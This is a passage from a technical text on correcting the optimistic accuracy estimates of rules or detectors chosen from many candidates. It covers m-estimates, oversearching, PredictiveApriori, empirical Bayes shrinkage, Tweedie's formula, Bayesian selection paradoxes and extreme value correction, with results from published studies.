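These methods can change the ranking of two rules only if the rules cover different numbers of examples. If both cover n examples, the m-estimate adds the same number to both numerators and the same number to both denominators, so the rule with more right answers stays ahead and tied rules stay tied. Wilson's lower bound also preserves the order, because it rises with the number of right answers when n is fixed.

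When detectors are scored for accuracy on the same test set, Laplace accuracy changes their scores but not their ranking. If one detector gets 45 of 50 examples right and another gets 43, their scores change from 0.90 and 0.86 to 0.885 and 0.846.

Rules that predict different classes are an exception, because the m-estimate may use a different prior value for each class. Suppose one rule gets 8 of 10 right for a class that makes up 30 percent of the data, and another gets 7 of 10 right for a class that makes up 70 percent. With m = 10, their scores are 0.55 and 0.70, so the second rule now ranks higher, even though both rules cover 10 examples. This can change a rule set's predictions, because when several rules apply to the same example, programs often use the prediction of the rule with the highest estimated probability.

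### An experiment with known true accuracies

A rule's true accuracy is unknown in real data, so Možina, Demšar and colleagues (2006) generated 300 artificial data sets for *Why Is Rule Learning Optimistic and How to Correct It*. Each data set had ten yes/no attributes, five of which were unrelated to the class. For each of the 32 combinations of the other five, they set a random probability that an example would be positive. They then created one example for each of the 1,024 combinations of all ten attributes and drew its class at random with the corresponding probability.

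On each data set, they used beam search with a width of five to find one rule, and repeated this with six values of m. They compared each rule's estimated accuracy with its true accuracy. The rank correlation in the table measures how well the estimates rank the 300 chosen rules by true accuracy.

| m | Mean squared error | Typical error (its square root) | Rank correlation | Mean true accuracy of chosen rules |
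|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.074 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.015 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

With raw confidence, the search always found a rule with a perfect score, although the average true accuracy of these rules was only 0.68. That gap accounts for 0.32², or about 0.10, of the mean squared error of 0.119. Smoothing with m = 50 reduced the mean squared error to 0.009, so the typical error in an estimate fell from 0.34 to 0.09. Smoothing did not improve the rules themselves, whose true accuracy stayed at 0.68 up to m = 20 and then fell slightly.

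Chance can explain the perfect scores. In these data, each added condition halves the number of examples a rule covers, so a rule with seven conditions covers exactly eight. There are 15,360 such rules, and about 60 of them would have a perfect score even if no attribute were related to the class.

The same design largely explains why smoothing did not help the choice. Možina and colleagues describe their data as constructed so that every rule covers the same number of examples. This is true only among rules of the same length, because a rule with L conditions covers 1,024/2ᴸ examples. The m-estimate therefore cannot change the order of rules of the same length. It can only make the search accept a shorter or longer rule.

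In these data, that probably made little difference to true accuracy. A condition on an unrelated attribute halves a rule's coverage and may raise its confidence by luck, but leaves its true accuracy unchanged. An overlong rule can therefore be overrated without being less accurate than the shorter rule it extends. But a very large m leads to rules so short that they mix good combinations of the useful attributes with poor ones, which may be why accuracy dipped at m = 100.

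Smoothing did improve the ranking of the 300 chosen rules. With raw confidence, every rule had an estimate of 1, so the estimates could not distinguish strong rules from weak ones. With the m-estimate at m = 20, the rank correlation with true accuracy was 0.72. Such a ranking is useful when a program has accepted several rules and must decide which to trust. Možina and colleagues still considered the m-estimate unsatisfactory, because it overrated the weaker rules and, at higher values of m, underrated the stronger ones. Their method corrects for the number of rules searched by using the distribution of the highest score that chance would produce.

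They also ran the comparison on 25 public data sets, estimating each rule's true accuracy from a held-out half of the data. No single value of m worked well on all of them. On Pima, a diabetes data set, the mean squared error fell from 0.48 with raw confidence to 0.04 with m = 100. On a data set about zoo animals, m = 2 reduced the error from 0.16 to 0.09, but m = 100 raised it to 0.47. On real data too, smoothing changed the estimates far more than it changed how well the rules ranked examples. The AUROC of the resulting classifiers varied by at most 0.07 on any data set across the six values of m.

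### Tuning m on real data

In most real tables, rules of the same length differ in coverage, so smoothing has more chances to change which rule is chosen. Janssen and Fürnkranz looked for the value of m that produced the most accurate rule sets on 27 public data sets. They learned the rules by hill-climbing, tried a wide range of values and then searched more finely around the best ones. They arrived at m = 22.466 but did not regard it as an exact optimum. The best value had been 14 at an earlier stage and 23.5 at another, so the decimals mean little.

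They then tested the result on 30 other data sets. The table includes weighted relative accuracy, whose ranking the m-estimate's approaches as m grows very large. This measure ranks rules by n × (confidence − p₀), so coverage strongly influences the ranking.

| Ranking measure | Accuracy, 27 tuning sets | Accuracy, 30 new sets | Conditions per rule set, new sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 82.4% | 76.2% | 128 |
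| Laplace accuracy | 82.3% | 76.9% | 117 |
| m-estimate, m = 22.466 | 85.9% | 78.7% | 46 |
| Weighted relative accuracy | 82.9% | 75.8% | 12 |

The tuned m-estimate was more accurate than raw confidence on 24 of the new data sets and less accurate on 6. It also produced much simpler rule sets. Laplace accuracy was only slightly better than raw confidence. The comparison of 5 of 5 with 80 of 100 would suggest this, since adding two imaginary examples is a weak correction. Weighted relative accuracy overcorrected and gave rules that were too general.

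Choosing m is itself a selection among candidates. The tuned m-estimate beat Laplace accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on the data sets used to choose m, but by only 1.8 on the others. Differences between the two groups of data sets may explain some of this drop, but regression to the mean would also produce one.

The advantage also did not carry over to CN2. When Janssen and Fürnkranz used the tuned m-estimate in that program, its average accuracy was 77.9 percent in one mode and 78.2 percent in the other, compared with 78.1 and 78.4 percent with CN2's default Laplace estimate. They had expected the programs to behave alike. The best m therefore seems to depend on the search procedure as well as the data, and the tuned value of 22.466 is at most a reasonable starting point.

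Azevedo and Jorge's results favour raw confidence, but under different conditions. They classified each new example by the highest-ranked rule that applied to it, and compared error rates on 17 data sets. Raw confidence had a lower error than Laplace accuracy on 11, a higher error on 4 and the same error on 2. Their minimum coverage had already removed the narrowest rules, which smoothing affects most. They also required a confidence of at least 0.5 and used a statistical test to remove trivial rules, so the minimum coverage may not fully explain the result. Conviction, a measure that also takes into account how common the predicted class is, did best overall.

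Smoothing can still be useful after the rules have been chosen. Sulzmann and Fürnkranz took rule sets from a program called Ripper and changed only the probabilities attached to the rules. They measured how well these probabilities ranked examples on 33 data sets. In one of their four settings, an ordered list of unpruned rules, m-estimates with m = 2 and m = 5 did significantly better than raw confidence. These values are much smaller than 22.466, but they were used to estimate probabilities rather than to choose rules.

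A more accurate estimate does not necessarily lead to a better choice. Janssen and Fürnkranz collected 87,380 rules and trained models to predict a rule's confidence on fresh data from its counts on the training data. A linear regression had an average error of 0.22, compared with 0.28 for a small neural network. Yet when they used each model to guide a rule search on 30 new data sets, the network gave slightly more accurate rule sets, at 77.8 percent against 77.4 percent. This can happen because a model that overrates every rule by the same amount still ranks them correctly.

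### When more searching makes the choice worse

Quinlan and Cameron-Jones (1995), in *Oversearching and Layered Search in Empirical Learning*, found that a wider search often led to lower accuracy on new data, even though examining more candidates should improve the chance of finding a good rule. They proposed starting with a greedy search, which keeps only the most promising option at each step, and widening it in stages until a stopping criterion applies. This layered search often gave more accurate results than either a greedy search or a moderately wide beam search.

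The coin-flip rules show how oversearching can happen. Suppose a greedy search finds the useful rule, which covers 100 examples and has a true accuracy of 0.80. A wider search finds the same rule but also scores ten coin-flip rules that cover 5 examples each. With probability 0.27, at least one of them has a perfect score and wins on raw confidence, so the winner's average true accuracy falls to 0.72. With 100 such rules, the probability rises to 0.96 and the average true accuracy falls to 0.51. An m-estimate with m = 10 and p₀ = 0.5 would rank the useful rule first more than 99 percent of the time.

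As Možina and colleagues note, David Jensen and Paul Cohen had already given a more general account of the problem in 2000. They traced three known faults of learning programs to the practice of scoring many items and keeping the one with the highest score. The first two are oversearching and overfitting, which here means adding too many conditions or branches. The third is a bias in choosing attributes. An attribute such as age offers dozens of cut-off points, while a yes/no attribute offers only one split, so the best cut-off on age has had more chances to score well by luck.

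Earlier evidence for this explanation came from decision trees, which split the data into ever smaller groups. Jensen (1997), in *Adjusting for Multiple Testing in Decision Tree Pruning*, removed branches using a Bonferroni adjustment, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. This produced better models, which supports the view that multiple comparisons are an important cause of overfitting.

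Oversearching turned out to depend on the ranking measure. In *A Re-evaluation of the Over-Searching Phenomenon in Inductive Rule Learning*, Janssen and Fürnkranz (2008) pointed out that the 1995 study had used only one measure and had approximated exhaustive search with a beam width of 512. They compared nine measures and found that more searching improved rule sets chosen by raw confidence or by the odds ratio, which compares the odds of the predicted class inside and outside the rule. More complex measures lost accuracy, and those that worked well with hill-climbing usually gained nothing from a wider search.

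The improvement for raw confidence is consistent with the coin-flip example, which assumes that the greedy search has already found the useful rule. In practice, hill-climbing on raw confidence can miss it. In the 2010 experiments, this combination produced long, relatively inaccurate rule sets, so there was much for a wider search to improve. Janssen and Fürnkranz concluded that a program should use one measure to score how good a partial rule could become with further conditions, and another to score how accurate a finished rule is likely to be.

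Limiting the length of rules also makes a wide search safer, because it reduces the number of candidates and excludes many of the narrowest ones. Rijnbeek and Kors (2010), in *Finding a Short and Accurate Decision Rule in Disjunctive Normal Form*, searched exhaustively for short rules and judged this a worthwhile alternative to greedy search for many problems. Ten yes/no attributes allow 59,048 rules of any length, but only 1,160 with at most three conditions. In a table like those of Možina and colleagues, each of the 1,160 would cover at least 128 examples, so a rule no better than a coin flip would have almost no chance of a perfect score.

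## Estimating expected accuracy from the whole pool of candidates

The m-estimate requires a prior value and a weight, and the right choice depends on how accurate the candidates tend to be. Scheffer (2001), in *Finding Association Rules That Trade Support Optimally against Confidence*, proposed estimating this from the data. His method draws many rules at random and uses a histogram of their accuracies as the prior. It then ranks rules by expected accuracy, which is the average true accuracy of the rules in the pool that have the same confidence and coverage.

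### From a histogram to a score

Let π(θ) be the share of rules in the pool whose true accuracy is θ. For a rule that is right on s of the n examples it covers, we average θ as for Laplace accuracy, but by Bayes' rule we also multiply the binomial probability of that record by π(θ):

E[θ | s, n] = ∫ θ × θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ π(θ) dθ / ∫ θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ π(θ) dθ

A flat histogram gives Laplace accuracy, and a histogram in the shape of a beta distribution gives the m-estimate. The formula also works for any other shape, which matters because the histograms Scheffer estimated could differ strongly from the standard shape that theory suggested.

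A hypothetical pool contains 1,000 rules, each covering 5 examples. Of these, 990 are coin flips, with a true accuracy of 0.5, and 10 are useful, with a true accuracy of 0.8. About 31 of the coin-flip rules and 3.3 of the useful ones get all five examples right. A rule that gets all five right therefore has a probability of 3.3/34.2, or just under 10 percent, of being useful. Its expected accuracy is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.096, or about 0.53.

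A rule that is right on 80 of 100 test cases is almost certainly useful, because that result is over 200 million times more likely if the rule's true accuracy is 0.8 than if it is 0.5. Its expected accuracy is 0.80. Laplace accuracy ranks these two rules in the opposite order.

| Record | Confidence | Laplace accuracy | Expected accuracy in this pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.857 | 0.529 |
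| 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.917 | 0.658 |
| 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 0.955 | 0.798 |
| 60 of 100 | 0.60 | 0.598 | 0.500 |
| 70 of 100 | 0.70 | 0.696 | 0.708 |
| 80 of 100 | 0.80 | 0.794 | 0.800 |

In this pool, a rule with a perfect record must cover at least ten examples before it is more likely to be useful than to be a lucky coin flip. The rule that is right on 70 of 100 examples has an expected accuracy slightly above 70%, because it is probably a useful rule that had bad luck rather than a coin flip that had extremely good luck.

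A different pool can reverse the order and make the narrow rule the better choice. If half the rules in the pool have a true accuracy of 0.80 and half have 0.98, the narrow rule, which is right on 5 of 5, has an expected accuracy of 0.93, while the rule that is right on 80 of 100 still has an expected accuracy of 0.80.

If the histogram is correct, choosing the rule with the highest expected accuracy is the best policy on average, and that expected accuracy is also a fair figure to report. But when detectors are scored on the same test, this method, like smoothing, can't rank a lower-scoring one above a higher-scoring one, whatever the histogram's shape. In that case it improves only the reported accuracy.

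### How PredictiveApriori searches

Scheffer built the formula into PredictiveApriori, an adaptation of Apriori, the standard program for finding association rules. These rules link sets of yes/no attributes, or items, such as "customers who buy beer and a TV magazine also buy chips." Apriori returns every rule that meets the user's minimum coverage and minimum confidence, whereas PredictiveApriori's users only choose how many rules they want.

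The program first estimates the histogram. For each rule length, it draws a fixed number of rules at random and measures their confidence, skipping any rule that covers nothing. There are far more long rules than short ones, so the program weights the results for each length by the number of possible rules of that length to keep short rules from having too much influence. With k items, there are C(k, i) ways to choose i of them and 2ⁱ − 1 ways to divide those between the rule's conditions and its prediction, which must contain at least one item, so the weight is C(k, i) × (2ⁱ − 1). With ten items, the pool contains 58,025 rules. Fewer than 2 percent use three items or fewer, and 79 percent use six or more.

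The search then builds sets of conditions from small to large and keeps a list of the best rules so far. Suppose the user wants ten rules, the histogram comes from the 99-to-1 pool above, and the tenth-best rule has an expected accuracy of 0.75. Even a rule that is right on every example it covers must cover at least 14 to beat that. The program can therefore discard every set of conditions that covers fewer than 14, along with all its extensions, because adding conditions never increases coverage. A rule that covers 100 examples must be right on at least 71 to enter the list. As better rules replace weaker ones, the minimum coverage rises, and the search ends when that minimum exceeds the size of the database.

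The program also removes redundant rules. If everyone who buys item a also buys c and d, then everyone who buys a and b does too, so a rule for buyers of a and b adds nothing. The program deletes a rule if another rule on the list has the same or fewer conditions and predicts the same or more. This reasoning is strictly valid only for rules without exceptions. When the general rule is right 80 percent of the time, a narrower version may be right 95 percent of the time, and deleting it loses that information.

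Expected accuracy alone doesn't show whether every condition in a rule contributes. Batal, Cooper and Hauskrecht, in *A Bayesian Scoring Technique for Mining Predictive and Non-Spurious Rules*, simulated 500 examples with ten attributes, only one of which affected the class. The data contained 1,257 sufficiently common sets of conditions. A standard significance test kept 284 of them as predictors of the class, and 245 remained after a correction for multiple testing. Many of these rules add irrelevant conditions to the one that matters, so they are accurate and would rank high on expected accuracy. Batal and colleagues instead compared each rule with all its simpler versions, which left only the important rule.

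Scheffer used fruit juice purchases and data from a mailing campaign to count how many rules each program had to consider, but he did not measure the rules' accuracy on new data. Apriori considered fewer when the minimum coverage was high, but the number of rules it considered grew rapidly as he lowered the minimum. A rule with high expected accuracy is evidently not always interesting. The top five juice rules were perfect on the training data and each covered more than 1,000 purchases, but one was only that every purchase was in the product group for fruit juice, and three were that particular markets sold only non-refillable containers.

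### A comparison on twelve data sets

In *Using Classification to Evaluate the Output of Confidence-Based Association Rule Mining*, Mutter, Hall and Frank (2004) tested whether the rules predict well. They used 12 public data sets with 24 to 1,000 examples and restricted both programs to rules that predict the class. On Scheffer's advice, they drew 1,000 random rules of each length and divided the histogram into 100 intervals. They ran Apriori with a minimum coverage of 1 percent and a minimum confidence of 0.5, and it ranked its rules by confidence and broke ties by coverage.

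The experiment used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after learning from the other nine. For each test example, the experiment measured how early in the ranking the first rule appeared that applied to the example and predicted it correctly. With 100 rules from each program, this rule came earlier in PredictiveApriori's ranking on two-thirds of the data sets. The differences on three data sets were not statistically significant.

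They then turned the rankings into classifiers. When each rule had a vote inversely proportional to its rank, PredictiveApriori was more accurate on 11 of the 12 data sets (all except balance), and the difference was significant on five. A second classifier gave all applicable rules an equal vote, and a third used only the first rule that applied. The table shows their accuracy averaged over the 12 data sets, calculated from Mutter and colleagues' figures for each one.

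| Rules kept | Equal votes, Apriori | Equal votes, PredictiveApriori | First rule, Apriori | First rule, PredictiveApriori |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61.2% | 67.4% | 66.5% | 70.9% |
| 100 | 65.5% | 77.4% | 72.1% | 79.0% |
| 500 | 74.4% | 77.3% | 78.2% | 79.8% |
| 1,000 | 78.2% | 76.3% | 80.4% | 79.9% |

Selecting rules by expected accuracy gave clearly better results when the classifier used few rules, but the advantage disappeared as the number of rules grew. The reversal was largest on tic-tac-toe, where PredictiveApriori classified 92 percent of the board positions correctly with 100 rules and equal votes, compared with 65 percent for Apriori. With 1,000 rules, PredictiveApriori fell to 73 percent and Apriori rose to 98 percent. On the wine data, the first-rule classifier was less accurate with PredictiveApriori for every number of rules, but the differences were not significant because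 the results varied so much between the ten test parts.

When Mutter and colleagues set no limit on the number of rules, PredictiveApriori produced fewer than Apriori on ten of the twelve data sets, the exceptions being balance and led7. On labor, which has only 57 examples, it produced 229 rules, compared with about 96,000 for Apriori. The differences shrank after a standard procedure pruned the lists to build a classifier. PredictiveApriori's final rule sets were smaller on six data sets, about equal on four and larger on two.

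PredictiveApriori was also slower on all 12. For tic-tac-toe, it took 39 minutes to learn and prune the rules, while Apriori took 24 seconds. By Scheffer's count, PredictiveApriori had considered fewer rules than Apriori except at high coverage thresholds, but the count did not include the time needed for each rule.

These results support ranking by expected accuracy for short lists, but they don't isolate the effect of the formula. PredictiveApriori also removes redundant rules, which makes a list of 100 more varied. Mutter and colleagues used a version of this removal step from an unpublished manuscript by Scheffer. It removes a narrower rule in favor of a more general one only if the general rule's expected accuracy is at least as high. Comparing the two rankings with the same removal step would show how much of the gain comes from the formula.

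### Why the histogram can shrink too little

The formula requires a histogram of true accuracies, but PredictiveApriori uses measured confidences instead. Noise spreads these out, so the candidates' accuracies seem to vary more than they do. Greater variation makes a high confidence more believable, so the formula shrinks high confidences too little.

The 99-to-1 pool shows how large this effect can be. Suppose every rule in the random sample covers 5 examples. The true accuracies are all 0.5 or 0.8, but about 3.4 percent of the sampled rules have a confidence of 1, and 16 percent have a confidence of 0.8. If we use these confidences as the prior, the expected accuracy of a rule that is right on 5 of 5 is 0.81 instead of 0.53. The rule that is right on 80 of 100 still gets 0.80, so it again ranks below the lucky narrow rule.

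If the sampled rules cover 100 examples each, the 5-of-5 rule gets 0.55, which is nearly correct. The error thus depends on how many examples are covered by the rules that dominate the histogram. In PredictiveApriori, the weighting by length makes long rules dominate, and these tend to cover the fewest examples.

Using a single histogram for all rules also assumes that true accuracy is unrelated to coverage. The histogram overrates narrow rules if they are mostly worse than wide ones, and underrates them if they are mostly better. Separate histograms for different levels of coverage would address this, but each would have less data.

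We can remove much of the noise. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) gives the example of flipping many coins twice, each with an unknown bias. About a quarter of the coins never land heads, half land heads once and a quarter land heads twice, so the raw histogram puts these groups at 0, 0.5 and 1. Used as a prior, this histogram would give a coin that landed heads twice an expected heads probability of 0.83.

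The same results show that nearly all the coins are fair. If a coin's probability of heads is p, it lands heads twice with probability p², so the share of coins that land heads twice estimates the average of p². That average is 0.25, and the average of p is 0.5. The variance of p is the average of p² minus the square of the average of p, or 0.25 − 0.5² = 0, so the coin that landed heads twice was lucky.

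With t flips per coin, the same approach gives the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵗ. Tian and colleagues then use linear programming to find a distribution that matches these averages. With enough coins, the error in the estimated distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/t, compared with 1/√t for the raw histogram. No method can improve on the 1/t rate for every possible population, because t flips per coin give no information about the averages of higher powers of p. Rules are harder to handle than coins because they differ in how many examples they cover, and because they often cover the same examples, which makes their errors dependent.

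### Empirical Bayes and Tweedie's formula

Scheffer's method is a form of empirical Bayes, which estimates the prior from the same collection of noisy results that it then corrects. When the noise in the scores is normally distributed, Tweedie's formula can correct them without estimating the prior. Bradley Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) presents the formula as a simple correction for the largest of many estimates and traces it to a 1956 report by Herbert Robbins.

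Suppose a candidate with true score θ has an observed score x with normal noise of variance σ². Let f(x) be the density of observed scores in the whole pool. This is the average of the noise density over all the true scores, so its derivative is

f′(x) = f(x) × (E[θ | x] − x)/σ²

Dividing by f(x) and rearranging gives Tweedie's formula:

E[θ | x] = x + σ² × (d/dx) log f(x)

The correction depends on the slope of the density at x. Above the centre of the pool, the density usually falls as scores rise, so the slope is negative and the formula lowers the score. It does this because there are more candidates just below x, which good luck could raise to x, than just above it.

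If both the true scores and the noise are normal, the log density has slope −(x − μ)/(τ² + σ²), where μ is the average and τ the spread of the true scores. This gives the earlier formula for regression to the mean. In the pool with a spread of 0.03, the correction for the detector that scored 0.92 on 50 examples is −0.0032 × 0.12/0.0041, or −0.094, so its expected accuracy is again 0.826.

In practice we must estimate the slope. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, a survey of methods for genetic studies, describes an approach that divides the range of observed scores into equal-width intervals and uses them to estimate the log density. Genetic studies suit this method because they test very many variants. Even so, the winner's score lies at an extreme, where there are few scores and the slope is hardest to estimate.

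A pool of 20 detectors is too small to show the shape of the density, so we have to assume it is normal and estimate its average and spread. Even then, the spread is hard to estimate. If the observed scores have a variance of 0.0041 and the noise has a variance of 0.0032, the difference of 0.0009 correctly implies a spread of 0.03. But a variance estimated from 20 independent scores has a standard error of about 0.0013. The data are therefore consistent with anything from no real differences to a spread of about 0.06, and the expected accuracy of the detector that scored 0.92 could be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.86. With 1,000 candidates, the plausible range for the spread narrows to between 0.023 and 0.036.

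If the detectors tend to fail on the same examples, noise spreads their scores less than the standard error suggests. Subtracting the full 0.0032 then leaves too little variance, or even a negative value.

### Whether a Bayesian must correct for selection

Like the formula for regression to the mean, the formulas for expected accuracy do not include the number of candidates tried, even though optimism grows with that number. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) describes two opposing positions. One is that selection changes which data sets we get to analyse, so the analysis must change too. The other, which dominated Bayesian writing until recently, is that our conclusions from the data we have should not depend on results we might have seen but did not.

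Philip Dawid set out the problem in 1994, arguing that a posterior distribution (the distribution of the true value, given the data) takes all the data into account, so it is the same whether we chose the candidate in advance or because it scored highest. He found nothing illogical in this but thought the usual mathematically convenient priors made an unreasonable assumption.

Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, checked the claim by simulation. He drew the true effects of ten drugs from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and added noise with a variance of 4 to get the observed effects. In 500 runs he picked one of the ten at random, and in another 500 he picked the one with the highest observed effect. The drugs picked the second way had higher observed effects, but the slope of a line predicting the true effect from the observed one was nearly the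 same, at 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the highest. The theoretical value is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20, in both cases. A given observed effect therefore implies the same true effect on average, whether the drug was picked at random or because it had the highest observed effect.

*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof that selecting candidates by a fixed criterion, such as a minimum score, does not change the posterior for a candidate's true score θ given its observed score x. Suppose we keep only candidates whose scores fall in some set S, which happens with overall probability P(S). Among the kept candidates, the joint density of θ and x is π(θ) × f(x | θ)/P(S), where f(x | θ) is the density of x for a candidate with true score θ, and the density of x is f(x)/P(S). When we divide the first by the second to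 get the posterior, P(S) cancels, leaving the same posterior as without selection.

The proof requires each candidate to have its own true value, drawn from the prior. Mudd and colleagues contrast two cases from online experiments. A company that tests many different product changes and launches those that do well can estimate their effects without a separate correction for selection. It does need a correction if it tests one change several times and uses only the tests that met the launch criteria, because all the tests share one true value and the discarded results also carry information about it.

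*Dawid's Selection Paradox* (Senn, 2013) gives a similar example in which someone splits 200 measurements of one treatment into ten groups of 20 and reports the group with the highest mean. The equivalent for detectors is to run one detector on ten test sets and report its best score. The remedy is to estimate the detector's accuracy from all ten test sets.

He explains that in the first case, having a fully specified prior means knowing the distribution of true effects, which is like having already measured thousands of drugs very precisely. The other nine drugs in the experiment therefore add almost nothing to what we know about the winner.

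We seldom know that much, so Senn's 2008 article assumes that the drugs belong to a chemical family whose average effect is uncertain. The other drugs' results then provide evidence about the family, and so about the top drug. In his numerical example, the noise variance is 0.5, the top drug has an observed effect of 3, and the others average 1. Without a family, the top drug's expected effect is 2. If all drugs in a family have the same true effect, the expected effect falls to 1.6 when the drug is the best of 2, to 1.27 when it is the best of 5, and to 1.01 when it is the best of 100. The number of candidates matters again because more results from the family give a more precise estimate of its average.

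The size of the adjustment depends on how much drugs within a family differ. If half the prior variance is within families, the expected effect in this example is 2 for any number of drugs. If more than half is within families, the expected effect rises slightly above 2. Senn found this dependence on the prior disturbing, since a single drug's result gives no information about how the variance is split. An empirical Bayes analysis gets part of this information from the candidates' scores, so its estimate for one candidate also depends on the scores of the others.

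### When the prior is wrong

The argument that selection needs no correction holds only if the prior describes the pool. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (Yekutieli, 2008) shows that a correction is necessary if the prior is non-informative (deliberately vague) or if the true value is a fixed constant.

Laplace accuracy is an example, because its prior gives every accuracy equal weight. In the earlier case of 20 detectors that all had a true accuracy of 0.80, the winner scored 0.899 on average. Laplace accuracy reduces this only to 0.884, so most of the optimism remains. With the correct prior for that pool, which puts all its weight on 0.80, the estimate for every detector would be exactly 0.80.

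A more informative prior can also give a poor estimate if its spread or mean is wrong. In the pool with a spread of 0.03, the winner's expected score is 0.920 and its expected true accuracy is 0.826. If we wrongly assume a spread of 0.06, we report 0.864. If we use the right spread but assume a mean accuracy of 0.85 instead of 0.80, we report 0.865. Both figures are closer to the expected true accuracy than the raw score is, but they are still about 0.04 too high.

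In a comment that the blog's host posted under Senn's 2013 article, Dawid warned that selecting by optimisation can make Bayesian results enormously more sensitive to the prior. A standard prior may then produce conclusions "you simply should not believe". The winner comes from the extreme of the pool, where the prior's tail determines how much to shrink the winner's estimated accuracy and we have the fewest data to check that tail.

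Mudd and colleagues tried to reduce this sensitivity by giving each experiment its own shrinkage factor, so that an unusually large effect can shrink less than the others. In simulations, ordinary shrinkage worked best when the prior was right. Their method held up better when the prior had the wrong average, when the true effects included more extreme values than a normal distribution allows, and when selection also depended on a second, correlated measure that the analysis ignored. The last could happen if someone chooses a detector partly for its low false-positive rate and then corrects only its accuracy estimate.

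They also analysed 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated. Compared with the raw estimates, ordinary shrinkage reduced the average absolute error by 12 percent and their method reduced it by 21 percent. The 90 percent intervals around the raw estimates had 92 percent coverage, which suggests that selection was mild in this collection. The collection is therefore a better test of shrinkage in general than of protection against a severe winner's curse.

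## Correcting the winner's score for the number of candidates tried

Shrinkage corrects a winner's score using what we know about the pool of candidates. If we know too little about the pool, we can correct for the search itself. One way is to run the same search on data with no real signal and see how well the best candidate does by luck. Another is to widen the winner's margin of error to allow for the number of candidates, or for how close their scores were.

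### Shuffling the labels

Možina and colleagues measure how high the best rule in a search scores by chance. They shuffle the class labels among the training examples, which breaks any link between the attributes and the class but leaves everything else unchanged, including the overlap between rules. They then run the search, record the best rule's score, and repeat the process about 100 times.

Confidence is a poor score for this purpose, because luck inflates it more for narrow rules. They use a likelihood-ratio statistic (LRS) instead. It sorts all the examples into a two-by-two table, by whether the rule covers them and whether they belong to the predicted class. It then compares the observed count O in each cell with the count E that we would expect if the rule and the class were unrelated:

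LRS = 2 × Σ O ln(O/E)

For one random rule picked in advance, this statistic roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. This holds whatever the rule's coverage, so the statistics of narrow and wide rules are comparable.

The best of many such statistics follows a different distribution. Extreme value theory, which describes the maximum of many random quantities, gives a Gumbel distribution:

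P(best LRS ≥ x) = 1 − exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β))

Here β is 2 regardless of how many rules the search considers, while μ grows roughly as twice the logarithm of that number. To estimate μ, Možina and colleagues take the median of the best scores on shuffled data and subtract 0.73. They do this separately for each maximum rule length, because there are more long rules than short ones.

Their worked example has 20 training examples, half of them positive. The search finds a rule with two conditions that covers 10 examples and is right on 8. If the rule were unrelated to the class, we would expect 5 examples in each cell of the two-by-two table of coverage against class, but the counts are 8, 2, 2 and 8. The statistic is therefore 2 × (16 ln 1.6 + 4 ln 0.4), or 7.7.

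Suppose the shuffled searches gave μ = 3 for rules of this length. The chance that a search of random data finds a statistic of at least 7.7 is then 1 − exp(−exp(−4.7/2)), or about 9 percent. A single random rule would reach 7.7 only 0.55 percent of the time, so the search raised the chance of a score this high about as much as 17 independent tries would.

The next step finds the statistic that a single rule, picked in advance, would exceed with the same probability of 0.09. In the chi-squared distribution this is 2.9. The last step converts 2.9 back into a number of right answers, s. If the table keeps its row and column totals, s solves

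4 × [s ln(s/5) + (10 − s) ln((10 − s)/5)] = 2.9

The solution is about 6.9, which gives a corrected accuracy of 0.69. The article prints 6.95 and 0.695.

This rule's Laplace accuracy would be 0.75 no matter how many others the program had tried, but the extreme value correction depends on the search. If a much wider search had given μ = 10, random data would produce a statistic of 7.7 or more 96 percent of the time, and the corrected accuracy would be 0.51.

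*Extreme value correction* (Možina, Demšar and colleagues, 2018) added a step that doubles the tail probability before converting it back to a likelihood-ratio statistic. The statistic is also large for rules that are wrong unusually often, but the program never accepts those, so for a single random rule, the chance of reaching a given value is only half what the chi-squared distribution gives. In the example, the tail probability rises from 0.09 to 0.18, which lowers the statistic to 1.8 and the corrected accuracy to 0.65.

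### How well the correction works on rules

On the 300 artificial data sets used to show how smoothing affects rule estimates, the 2006 version of the correction gave a rank correlation of 0.83 between estimated and true accuracy, compared with 0.72 for the best m-estimate. The mean squared error fell from 0.009 to 0.007, so the typical error fell only from 0.09 to 0.08. The chosen rules had a mean true accuracy of 0.68, the same as with raw confidence. The correction therefore improved the accuracy estimates and the ranking of rules from different data sets, but not the choice of rule within each data set.

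The correction's advantage over smoothing was clearer on the 25 public data sets, where no single value of m had worked well. Its mean squared error was the lowest or tied for lowest on 19 of them. Averaged over all 25, the error was 0.26 with raw confidence, 0.10 with m = 2 and 0.05 with the correction. The correction's error was 0.05 on the diabetes data, where heavy smoothing had done best, and 0.04 on the zoo data, where heavy smoothing had failed badly.

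A program could also get small errors by returning a single rule that covers every example and reporting the class's share of the data. Možina and colleagues therefore checked how well the rules ranked test examples. The corrected estimates had an AUROC similar to that of the m-estimates on most data sets, higher on a few (0.84 against at most 0.78 on census data) and lower on wine (0.94 against 0.98).

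The 2018 article compared the correction with six other methods on 39 public data sets, ranking the accuracy of their estimates from 1 (best) to 7 (worst). The correction had an average rank of 1.6, and the next method, the m-estimate with m = 22, averaged 3.3. A formula by Pedro Domingos also allows for the search, by raising m with the rule's length, the beam width and the number of attributes, and it averaged 4.1.

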